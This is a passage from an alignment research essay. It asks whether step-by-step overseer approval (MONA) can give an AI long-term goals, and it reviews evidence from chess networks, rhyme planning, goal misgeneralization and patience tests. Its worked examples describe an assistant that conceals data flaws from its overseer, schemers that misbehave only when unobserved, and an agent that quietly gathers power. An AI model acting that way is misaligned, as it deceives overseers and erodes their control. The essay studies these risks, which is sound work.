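Approval here is the score the assistant expects for the current step, and the forecast is its own estimate of the project's chance of success. The weight w measures how much success matters to the assistant apart from approval. If w is 0, all its foresight is inherited.

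During training, the assistant sometimes finds a flaw in the project's data, which it can report or conceal. Reporting the flaw may delay the project, but the overseer usually notices when a report leaves something out. After training, the assistant finds a flaw that the overseer would consider minor but that would probably lead the client to cancel the project.

| Situation | Option | Approval | Forecast | Total if w = 0.1 | Total if w = 0.8 |
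|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Honest report | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Training | Concealment | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| New | Honest report | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| New | Concealment | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.17 |

In training, the assistant is honest when 0.7 + 0.5w is greater than 0.4 + 0.9w, which is true when w is below 0.75. An assistant with a weight of 0.1 therefore behaves the same as one with a weight of 0 and gets the same approval, so training does not correct the weight. In the new situation, concealing the flaw lowers approval by only 0.05 and raises the forecast by 0.7, so any weight above 0.05 / 0.7, or about 0.07, is enough to make the assistant conceal it.

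In every conflict of this kind, the threshold is the approval lost divided by the success gained. Training can therefore remove a small weight only if it includes cases where giving up a little approval greatly improves the forecast. These cases are hard to use because the overseer scores the two options almost equally, so a small scoring error can hide the difference.

A small weight also limits how much approval the assistant will give up. Forecasts of success lie between 0 and 1, so an assistant with w = 0.1 never gives up more than 0.1 of approval. But this limit disappears if the assistant cares about something without an upper bound, such as the total number of successful projects. A plan expected to produce enough successes could then outweigh any loss of approval.

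### Random choices and frequent conflicts

The calculation assumes that the assistant always takes the option with the highest total. In reinforcement learning, a language model usually samples its actions with some randomness. Suppose the assistant's chance of being honest in the training situation is

$$P(\text{honest}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.3 - 0.4w)/0.1}}$$

Here 0.3 − 0.4w is honesty's lead over concealment, and the 0.1 sets the amount of randomness. The assistant conceals the flaw 5% of the time with w = 0 and 27% of the time with w = 0.5. Even a weight far below 0.75 now loses some approval, so training on these conflicts lowers it. The effect is weak when w is already small, since lowering w from 0.1 to 0 raises the average approval by less than 0.01.

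Randomness also creates pressure in the opposite direction. On most steps, the option that the overseer prefers is also the one more likely to lead to success. Say it has an approval of 0.7 and a forecast of 0.9, while the alternative has 0.4 and 0.5. Caring about success now makes the assistant more reliable. It picks the better option 95% of the time with w = 0 and 99% of the time with w = 0.5. The weight that earns the most approval overall depends on how common the conflicts are:

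| Share of steps with a conflict | Weight that earns the most approval |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.31 |
| 37% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0 |

With these numbers, training would bring the weight below the level that is dangerous in the new situation only if more than a third of all steps involved a conflict. The table is for a fixed amount of randomness. If training also makes the assistant's choices less random, both pressures fade, and any weight below 0.75 can persist.

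The calculation also assumes that the assistant gives success the same weight in every situation. It might instead learn to conceal flaws only when the overseer is unlikely to notice, without caring any less about success. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, makes a similar point about honeypots, which are staged opportunities for an AI to misbehave. Guards may catch and punish a prisoner for several escape attempts, but he still wants to leave and will do so if a riot opens the front gate.

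The comparison is imperfect because guards can't change a prisoner's wishes directly, whereas training changes whatever parameters produced the choice. If the assistant concealed the flaw despite correctly predicting low approval, training has no mistaken prediction about the overseer to fix. Lowering w would then raise the assistant's score, but so would learning a narrow exception.

### Does training attach value to whatever correlates with approval?

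Research on current language models gives premise 3 some support. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. It proves that, for a simple class of policies, both methods give some weight to features that merely correlate with what makes a response better. According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), a post about the same work, this happens even with unlimited data and no mistaken preferences.

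In one experiment, a small language model from Meta chose between two hotels for a user. In the training examples, the hotels' ratings correlated with irrelevant details such as street numbers. After ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), the model chose poorly when the researchers removed or reversed the correlation.

A forecast of the client's reaction predicts approval far better than a street number predicts a hotel's quality, so a policy might well give the forecast some weight of its own. However, the hotel model only made single choices, and a bias toward certain street numbers is very different from a desire that leads a system to make plans.

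The researchers' remedy is "tie training", which adds pairs of equally good options and labels the winner at random or both ways. In the experiment, this made the model rely less on irrelevant details. To use this on the assistant, developers would need pairs of steps that the overseer rates equally but that have different forecasts of success. Those pairs may be hard to find when the overseer's approval is itself a judgment about future usefulness. Most would come from cases where the overseer and the assistant disagree about the future, or where the overseer also cares about something else, such as honesty.

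### Replies from Karnofsky and Shah

Karnofsky agreed that a harmful goal could arise this way, but he considered it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. In a 2023 comment thread, he explained that step-by-step training was meant mainly to make dangerous aims less likely to form, and less to contain a system that already had them.

Byrnes replied that a system could come to do harm in two ways. It might do something harmful a little, perhaps by accident, get rewarded for it, and then do it more and more. Or it might already want to do something harmful and wait for an opportunity. Byrnes accepted that judging steps in advance would help with the first problem but thought the second would remain.

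Byrnes thought harmless rewards could still teach a system the wrong lesson. For example, it could come to want reward by any means necessary, and then try to break out of its restricted environment without ever having done anything similar. Karnofsky later expressed the modest hope that a system might not develop harmful behavior if training never rewards it, even if it could.

Much of their disagreement came from different expectations about how developers would build powerful AI. Byrnes shared Karnofsky's optimism about a system that learns almost everything by imitating human writing, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. Such a system would probably plan only in ways that are typical of people, and people don't typically launch coups. But Byrnes expected reinforcement learning to become much more important. Karnofsky thought his argument would still hold for a system trained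 entirely by reinforcement learning if overseers judged every step without knowing its outcome.

If Karnofsky is right, developers have a reason to prefer approval over ordinary rewards, but they can't infer from his comparison how likely a long-term goal is under either method. Byrnes made a similar point. When Karnofsky suggested that misleading correlations might do less harm under approval training, Byrnes said he would describe that as a claim that training on outcomes is even worse.

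In July 2025, in comments on Byrnes's article about scheming, Shah argued that rewards depend only on what a system did over some limited period, so he expected it to seek power only if doing so increased its reward within that period. He would say the same of ordinary reinforcement learning, where he thought the period was still fairly short. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited in this way, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan.

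Shah nevertheless agreed that training designed to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones. He gave this as a reason for using MONA even if ordinary training is already limited in time. But he thought Byrnes had shown only that "this might happen" and should draw a more measured conclusion. Byrnes accepted the criticism and moved the point to a footnote, where he calls it a "things might go wrong" argument. By then, his main objection to MONA was that it would make AI systems much less capable.

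In 2023, Byrnes asked whether such an AI would have longer-term preferences and answered "probably!" He and Shah both take the possibility seriously but disagree about how likely it is. Neither gave a probability in this exchange.

### Goals that reach past the rewarded period

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes several ways a model could come to care about consequences its training never measures. Carlsmith uses "incentivized episode" for the period after an action in which training directly punishes a model for ignoring consequences. Under MONA, this period ends when the overseer scores the step, so a preference about the client's later reaction counts as a *beyond-episode goal*. He notes that an overseer with perfect foresight would give the same training signal as one who waited for the outcome. He still excludes predicted consequences from the incentivized episode, but lists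 prediction as one way short episodes could produce a long-term planner.

One reason to expect beyond-episode goals is that goals don't normally come with a time limit. A model given five minutes to solve each math problem may learn to want the problem solved, with no five-minute limit on that goal. But Carlsmith also points out that a model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem someday would earn a low score, so training would discourage this. The goal survives only if it seldom leads to such choices, or if training is too imprecise to remove it.

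Developers can deliberately look for these choices. If a model has learned to collect gold coins for all time, they can offer it a few coins now or more coins later and penalize it for choosing later. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this may take the coins now to protect its goal from being changed. Language models are trained on text about AI training before approval training begins, so they may already understand that they are in training when developers using MONA run this test.

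Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a long-term goal because the goal makes a model behave well in training. Suppose a model is curious in a way that sometimes lowers its reward. If it also cared about satisfying its curiosity in the distant future, it might cooperate for now so that it could do so later, and its reward would rise. But training makes tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the reward. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that such adjustments could produce a long-term goal, but he doubts that a suitable series of them is always available. He compares the task to slightly adjusting the brain of someone who mainly wants to see their family so that they become devoted to the distant future.

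The case closest to MONA is a company that rewards an AI for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. Carlsmith argues that if the overseer is a good judge and hard to manipulate, the AI might do as well or better by pursuing profit directly, because it wouldn't spend time thinking about the overseer. Employees with perceptive bosses are in a similar position. Training might then favor a long-term goal over score prediction, rather than just leave the goal in place.

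All this assumes that training is limited to one step, which is easy to get wrong. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and other researchers in which an agent could either take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The learning algorithm was supposed to ignore later days, but with some settings, Q-learning agents still learned to give almost 90% of the time. They estimated the value of giving by averaging past rewards. Agents that often gave had also often received a gift from the day before, so the estimate credited giving with points that came from the earlier gift. An agent that kept separate estimates for days with and without a gift would have learned that taking the point always earned more that day.

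Long-term goals can also remain from earlier training on outcomes, or arise when developers choose among whole training runs. Neither source depends on the approval scores for single steps.

### When selection is indifferent between motives

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a more general way to think about which goals survive. They treat training as a selection process. A pattern of computation in a model gains influence if the actions it favors cause training to strengthen it. Three kinds of motive can do equally well in their basic model:

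- A *reward-seeker* wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- A *schemer* wants something that it can get only by keeping its influence after training, so it seeks reward as a means to that end.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower drives that together lead to high reward in the training tasks.

Selection does not favor one motive over another when both lead to the same actions throughout training. In the worked example, an assistant with a weight of 0.1 and one with a weight of 0 take the same actions throughout training as long as neither acts at random.

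Approval that ignores outcomes weakens the link between actual outcomes and what training reinforces. Mallen and Shlegeris think this can reduce some dangerous motives that aim at outcomes. But in their model it doesn't change how strongly training selects for schemers, because a schemer will seek whatever training rewards.

They also describe a motive outside these three groups. A company might want an AI to advance AI research over many years. Because it can't wait for the results, it might reward the AI for steps that seem to bring progress. If the AI comes to value the progress itself, this motive correlates with reward "by construction", because the developers designed the reward to track progress. The same applies to the faithful planner from the previous section and to any assistant whose long-term goal is close enough to the overseer's.

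When selection doesn't favor one motivation over another, other tendencies of training can determine which one the model ends up with. For the reasons given in the previous section, simplicity may favor reward-seekers and schemers over kludges, while speed may favor kludges. The large number of long-term goals that could motivate scheming may also favor schemers. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) notes that a schemer needs a way to recognize when it should stop seeking reward. If the model never uses this ability during training, it may lose it and become an ordinary reward-seeker.

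This last argument seems weaker for the assistant that wants its projects to succeed. It rarely needs to pretend, and its forecasts of success help it choose the right action on most steps, so it keeps using the mechanisms behind its preference during training.

More varied training could favor general motives over habits. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL* (2026), reasoning about reward competes with task-specific habits. Such reasoning can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as it gives an advantage on average, it carries over well between tasks, and the training is varied enough. The model makes strong simplifying assumptions and has not yet been tested on real training runs. It also deals with motives that aim at reward. Planning toward outcomes might benefit from variety in the same way, but so might predicting the overseer's scores.

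A policy that cares only about approval can still have a long-term goal if it wants approval on later steps as well as the current one. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), which considers reward-seekers in general, argues that if training episodes are isolated from each other, a model has few chances to sacrifice reward now for more reward later, so training may never correct its desire to do so. If episodes affect each other, training either corrects that desire or teaches the model to hide it. The post tentatively estimates a 55% chance that near-future reward-seekers will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they will care about later episodes and protect that goal, and a 20% chance that they will care about later episodes without protecting it.

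These estimates don't cover MONA, where one step leads directly to the next. An assistant that wanted approval later would often have a chance to give up some approval now to get it, for example by using part of its current draft for instructions that make the next step easier. Training would discourage this only when doing so lowered the current step's score.

Training may not permanently settle whether an AI has a long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the original account leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own aims, which might turn out to be the main influence on them. It also predicts that motives will change during use as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other. A preference too weak to affect any choice in training could then grow stronger when nobody is scoring the steps.

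## What do experiments with far-sighted teachers show?

The most direct experiment would train a policy on step-by-step approval and then check whether it had adopted the approver's long-term goal. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that did this. The MONA paper measured reward hacking, and Heath measured reward hacking and how often the agent completed the intended task.

Two papers from 2026 come close to testing the effect of far-sighted teachers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* is about detecting reward-seekers, which are models that do what they believe a grader rewards. The paper notes that when no grader is present, the approval such a model was tracking is undefined, so nothing ties its behavior to the developers' intentions. However, it studies whether models seek reward, not whether far-sighted approval gives them long-term aims.

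In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a "Teacher" model read complete attempts at a task and scored how much each action had helped, without seeing the rewards or whether the attempt had succeeded. The researchers combined these scores with outcome rewards to train two small language models on simulated household tasks and online shopping. The trained models outperformed their teacher, especially on tasks the teacher rarely completed itself. But the teacher judged with hindsight, and the training also rewarded outcomes directly, so this was not myopic training on foresight.

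The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from chess programs that learned from far-sighted teachers, language models trained to predict one word at a time, an agent that learned alongside an expert, and chat models tested for patience.

### Learning chess one move at a time

Chess is the closest case, because a strong chess program can judge a single move by its consequences many moves later. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 as the teacher in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor.

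They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the scores. The largest version had 270 million parameters. The system plays the legal move with the highest predicted score, without searching through possible continuations. The researchers shuffled the positions before training, so the network learned from separate positions and never from the course of a game.

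| Player | Searches during play | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2620 | 99.6% |

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, and the network had to find the whole sequence of moves to solve a puzzle. Training on one move at a time can therefore produce strong play over many moves, which is consistent with the theorems about perfect approval. The network was still rated about 400 points below its teacher.

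The experiment differs from MONA in two relevant ways. Stockfish scores moves by searching through simulated continuations, so its scores count as outcome-dependent approval. The network also received a score for every legal move, including terrible ones, whereas an overseer normally scores only the action the policy took. Training was therefore much more likely to correct the network's mistaken predictions about untried moves.

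The system is built to predict scores, which can differ from wanting to win. Ruoss and colleagues assigned 100% to every move after which Stockfish found a forced checkmate, however many moves away, so a move that leads to mate in two gets the same score as one that leads to mate in nine. A player who wanted to win would usually choose the faster mate, to leave less room for mistakes, but nothing in the scores favors it. The network also receives only the current position as input, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers had to add a workaround for this.

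### Future moves inside a chess network

A high rating doesn't show whether a network chooses its moves by working out what will happen or by recognizing an enormous number of patterns. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, looks ahead. Leela normally combines this network with a search program, but the paper studied the network alone. The network had learned by imitating the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its teacher was far-sighted too.

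The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve them, and those that Leela got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the rook's move before it chooses the knight's.

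Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. This allowed three tests:

1. *Replacing the activations of one square.* The researchers changed a small detail of the position that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations of a single square into a run on the original. When they did this in a middle layer for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average. That is enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, apart from the changed square and the destination of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55.
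2. *Cutting connections.* An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions, which here are squares. One head often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This was a much larger effect than cutting the head's 4,095 other connections all at once.
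3. *Reading out the future move.* A small additional model, trained on Leela's activations, predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same method applied to a network with random parameters reached 15%.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen positions where look-ahead was likely, did not know the exact algorithm, and had not tested whether the network compares different lines of play.

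*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found effects from the player's third and fourth moves, although the fourth seemed close to the network's limit. On 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to weigh alternatives. The effects depended heavily on the type of position, and the head that stood out in the original study mattered much less in some types. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to break down Leela's computation and also found that it processes several tactical considerations in parallel.

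### Foresight that loses to a habit

Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but the network ended up choosing another. Some of these puzzles could be solved with an immediate checkmate.

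They repeated the three tests on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. So the network contained the relevant information but didn't use it to choose its move.

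The correct move usually began a line that gave up material, and the network tended to replace it with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers favored moves that improve safety, such as protecting the king, more than earlier layers did. When they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

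The teacher did not favor cautious moves on the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran Leela's original training search on them, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The positions had probably never come up in training, and the network applied to them a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games. The evidence that caution causes these mistakes comes from a single network and from human-designed measures of safety, which may not match what the network represents.

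In this small example, the policy behaves differently from its far-sighted teacher in unfamiliar situations, but it follows a simple habit rather than a plan of its own.

### Why look-ahead is not yet a goal

A network can better predict the move that a search program would choose if it represents what happens next. It needs that information whether it is predicting scores or planning in order to win. The experiments on Leela show that the network contains information about future moves and that this information affects its choice. They can't show whether the network uses it to predict scores or to plan a win, because in almost every position the move that the teacher prefers is also the best move for winning.

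In the market report task, if researchers found that the assistant represents the client's reaction while writing the draft, they could also rule out the simplest habits, but they could not tell whether the assistant is predicting a score or planning.

It is also uncertain whether Leela's look-ahead came from the teacher's judgments of single moves. Leela has two outputs that share most of the network. Training matches one to the search program's choices and the other to the final result of the game, so look-ahead could have developed because it helps predict who wins. Ruoss and colleagues' network avoids this problem because it was trained only on Stockfish's scores. Jenner and colleagues think this network may also have learned look-ahead, but they tested only Leela.

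### Why next-word training is not strictly short-sighted

Language models seem to offer a cleaner case of myopic training. In the first stage, called pretraining, they learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that people have written. Each prediction gets its own error score. But a transformer reuses the internal values it computed at earlier positions when it makes later predictions, so errors in those later predictions also change how it computes the earlier values. If h_t stands for the internal values at position t, L_k for the error in the prediction made at position k, and L for the total error, then training adjusts h_t according to

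$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t} + \sum_{k>t} \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial h_t}$$

The sum on the right is the influence of later predictions. Because of it, training can favor computing something now that is useless for predicting the next word but helpful ten words later.

Wu and colleagues call this "pre-caching" in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). The alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that whatever helps with the next word also happens to help with later words. To test the two explanations, the researchers trained models with the sum removed, which makes the training truly myopic, and measured how much worse the models became. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became only slightly worse, which favors breadcrumbs. In larger models, the difference was no longer negligible.

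How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what it has to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's internal values reveal about tokens it hasn't produced yet. They revealed little beyond the next few tokens for text generated from a simple grammar, but much more about distant tokens for a task that is easier to solve backward from the end, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

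During pretraining the text is fixed, so a model's prediction at one position can't change which words come later. Training therefore rewards the model for preparing for later words, but not for steering toward words that are easy to predict.

Something similar could happen in MONA when the policy is a transformer and the prompt for the second step contains the text of the first. Training on approval for sending the market report would then also change how the model processes the draft, so that it extracts information useful for sending. This still wouldn't reward different wording in the draft, but it means that keeping reward from passing between steps does not make every computation in the first step short-sighted.

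### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers reported that at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, the model already represented possible rhyme words for the second. Changing these representations changed the second line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out that the researchers found such representations in only about half of the poems they examined.

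That paper looked for the same thing in small open models. Across 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 generated lines, interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The models seemed to choose the rhyming word only when they reached it. A second method, which does not depend on identifying particular representations, also found no plan at the line break. The researchers suggest that this kind of planning may appear only above a certain size, between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they assume is at least hundreds of times larger.

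*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) supports the link with size but finds that the planning is limited. It separates forward planning, in which a representation of the rhyme word leads the model to produce it, from backward planning, in which that representation also makes the model choose earlier words that lead up to it. When the researchers pushed Qwen-3 models toward a new rhyme, those with 8 to 14 billion parameters switched to it but showed little sign of choosing the words in between to lead up to it. When the researchers kept those words but stopped pushing, the models went back to the original rhyme about 60% of the time.

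*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more backward planning. In some of the 23 models it covers, changing activations at the line break did alter the rhyme. The researchers also asked questions whose answers begin with different articles, such as "an eye". In all 23 models, pushing the model toward one answer changed the article it wrote first. Choosing "an" before "eye" takes very little foresight, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Short preparation seems to be common, but preparing a whole line is harder to find and probably depends on the model's size and the task.

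In approval training, a couplet would fit within a single step, and the overseer would score it as a whole. These studies don't test whether a model would carry a plan from one scored step to the next. A model can also plan a rhyme without having any preference about what happens after the poem.

### An agent that followed the wrong expert

In chess and language, the ability to look ahead is easy to mistake for a goal. In an experiment on learning from a partner, an agent observed an expert but learned something other than the expert's goal. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes the agent, which moves around a simulated landscape with obstacles and earns rewards for visiting marked locations in an order it doesn't know at the start. During training, an expert bot sometimes visited the locations in that order, then disappeared partway through.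 The agent learned to follow the bot, remember its route, and continue alone.

Shah and other researchers use this agent as their main example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They paired it with an "anti-expert" that visited the locations in the worst possible order. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than an agent that moves at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake. In the original experiments, the agent repeated a wrong route even after its partner had gone.

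The reward depended only on the agent's own visits, not on following anyone. But every expert in training had been nearly perfect, so an agent that followed its partner also visited the locations in the right order. The agent was also trained separately to predict where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.

The agent received demonstrations and ordinary rewards, not approval for each step, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it does count against the assumption that a policy trained alongside a far-sighted expert will naturally take on the expert's goal, since tracking the expert can be easier than adopting its goal. In the market report task, the equivalent would be an agent that predicts scores without aiming to help the client.

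The original researchers suggested training with a wider variety of experts, including some that are unreliable or have different aims. That should work when the reward comes from the environment, because an agent then gets less reward if it follows a bad expert. Under approval training, it could instead teach the agent to copy unreliable overseers, because they reward it for predicting their mistakes.

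### How patient are chat models?

If training on ratings of single replies passed on the raters' concern for the future, chat models might show a stable preference for later benefits. Researchers have tested this with questions from economics, such as whether to take a smaller payment now or a larger one later. They often summarize the answers with the formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D. A larger k means less patience.

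*LLM economicus?* (2024) reported that all the models it tested were less patient than people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found that models were more patient than people in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). They gave language models a standard questionnaire and got values of the discount rate k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a typical person would value $100 received in 100 days at about $43 today, and a model with k = 0.005 would value it at $67. The two studies used different models and different questions, so the difference in their results may not reflect a trend.

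Several other results suggest these numbers don't describe a settled preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and found that most models' choices did not follow the expected pattern, in which waiting becomes less attractive as the delay grows and more attractive as the payment grows. In Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues' *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), reasoning models chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future, and also tended to favor the future when they answered as an AI making its own decision.

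Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models use a deadline sensibly. The model could choose $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and the prompt gave a deadline of one to five years, so only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half of the time. Its answer depended mostly on which option came first. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, including o3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the six-month option at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models used a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

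More capable models seem to choose more consistently. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger amount later, repeating each question 20 times and reversing the order of the options in half of them. It then found the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices and measured how well it fitted. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the models were choosing on behalf of a user, so a patient answer might be good financial advice, and it doesn't show what the model would try to bring about for itself.

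#### What else could explain the patience

Pretraining on human writing could produce all of these results without any approval, because that writing includes financial advice, economics textbooks and stories about people who plan for the future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that the choices of more capable models come closer to the formula above, which psychologists and economists developed to describe people. Learning human patterns of choice from text would produce this result, but so could training with raters who have the same patterns. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them, and the researchers included questions about longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a moral priority.

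Pretraining also complicates the studies of rhyme, because good human couplets already contain planning. The chess networks don't have this problem, because Leela learned from games it played against itself, and Ruoss and colleagues took positions from human games but scores from Stockfish. However, chess rarely lets us separate the teacher's aim from the scores it gives.

Training on outcomes is just as hard to rule out. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner learned partly through reinforcement learning on whether their final answers were correct, which can reward planning across a long chain of reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned partly by imitating a larger model, a process called distillation, and may have picked up its time preferences that way. All the patience tests described here used finished models, after these influences had mixed, so a model's patience might come from its raters,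 the books it learned to predict, or later training that rewarded results.

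## Which of the overseer's aims come through, including unintended ones?

An overseer's scores can reflect aims that the overseer never meant to teach. The most worrying are *instrumental aims*, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Money, information, influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so almost any overseer has some reason to approve of steps toward them. If approval training passes these aims on, even an overseer with quite modest goals could train a policy to seek power.

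### The berry-collecting agent

In the discussion of Ngo's 2020 critique, Shah argued that most simple rewards give an agent a reason to gain power, while approval almost never does unless the overseer thinks gaining power is right. Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If it earns points for berries, it has a reason to acquire anything that helps it collect more. If an overseer instead approves of each action to the extent that they expect it to lead to more berries, the agent learns to acquire the same things, as long as the overseer's expectations are correct.

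Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get more berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. He compared this to a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go in circles collecting points. A person scoring its actions would not have approved of the circling. Shah accepted that a person assigning rewards by hand might also have prevented it, but thought people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

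Ngo was not persuaded, arguing that designers can also penalize unauthorized power in an ordinary reward if they are equally able to notice it. He also saw no benefit in most ways of approving actions being safe if none of those ways produced a competent agent.

The table lists possible steps on a berry farm to show where the two kinds of training differ. In this example, every step really does lead to more berries.

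| Step | Overseer's view | Reward for berries | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ladder | Useful and harmless | Reinforces it | Reinforces it |
| Locks the neighbors out of their fields | Useful but unacceptable | Reinforces it | Discourages it |
| Carries out a trade that the overseer can't follow | Pointless | Reinforces it | Doesn't reinforce it |
| Asks for the key to one more shed | Slightly useful and harmless | Reinforces it | Reinforces it |

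The request for a key is the difficult case because one more key is harmless, but an agent that keeps asking for keys may end up controlling the farm.

Turner compared an agent rewarded when he has a fun day with one rewarded when he approves of its actions because he thinks they will lead to fun. He expected the first agent to take over the world. He would approve of some self-protection by the second, since he wouldn't want it to break, but he doubted that such approvals would add up to a dangerous policy. Ngo replied that they could, because they all serve the same outcome. Turner also accused Ngo of conflating manipulation of the overseer with power-seeking, arguing that an agent can manipulate its overseer without seeking power.

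The overseer approves of every request for a key for the same reason, so the approvals are not independent. But an overseer who can see how many keys the agent already holds can score the hundredth request differently from the first. The agent can build up power unnoticed if the overseer judges each request in isolation or can't easily see what the agent has acquired.

The danger also depends on how thoroughly the agent searches for actions that get approval. Another participant imagined an agent that could search every possible action for the one with the highest approval. If approval has no upper limit, that action might well resemble taking over the world. The participant thought a more realistic agent would manipulate only the overseer and their immediate surroundings.

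### When a small error stays small

Ngo also questioned what "small" means in Shah's claim that small errors in approval rarely reward catastrophes. An error might seem small because it affects only a few situations, but a minor fault in how the overseer decides what to approve can affect a great many.

Demski's test of whether an error stays local or spreads through many judgments deals with this problem. Suppose an assistant manages a project for 100 steps. At each step, it can do useful work, which deserves a score of 1.0, or ask for a larger budget, which deserves 0.8. Two overseers make different mistakes:

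- **Independent slips.** One overseer's scores are each off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a single comparison, the budget request comes out ahead 24% of the time. Over many comparisons the errors cancel out, and training favors useful work.
- **One shared mistake.** The other overseer always overrates growth in the budget, adding 0.3 to every request, but scores useful work correctly. Requests now score 1.1, so training favors them at every step. If each request raises the budget by 2%, it ends up about seven times its original size.

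If both overseers score the two options equally often, their average errors are almost the same, at 0.16 for the first overseer and 0.15 for the second. The average error is therefore a poor indicator of the harm.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies of language models trained on automatically computed rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. For answers that are simply right or wrong, they give a formula for the effect of random errors:

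$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

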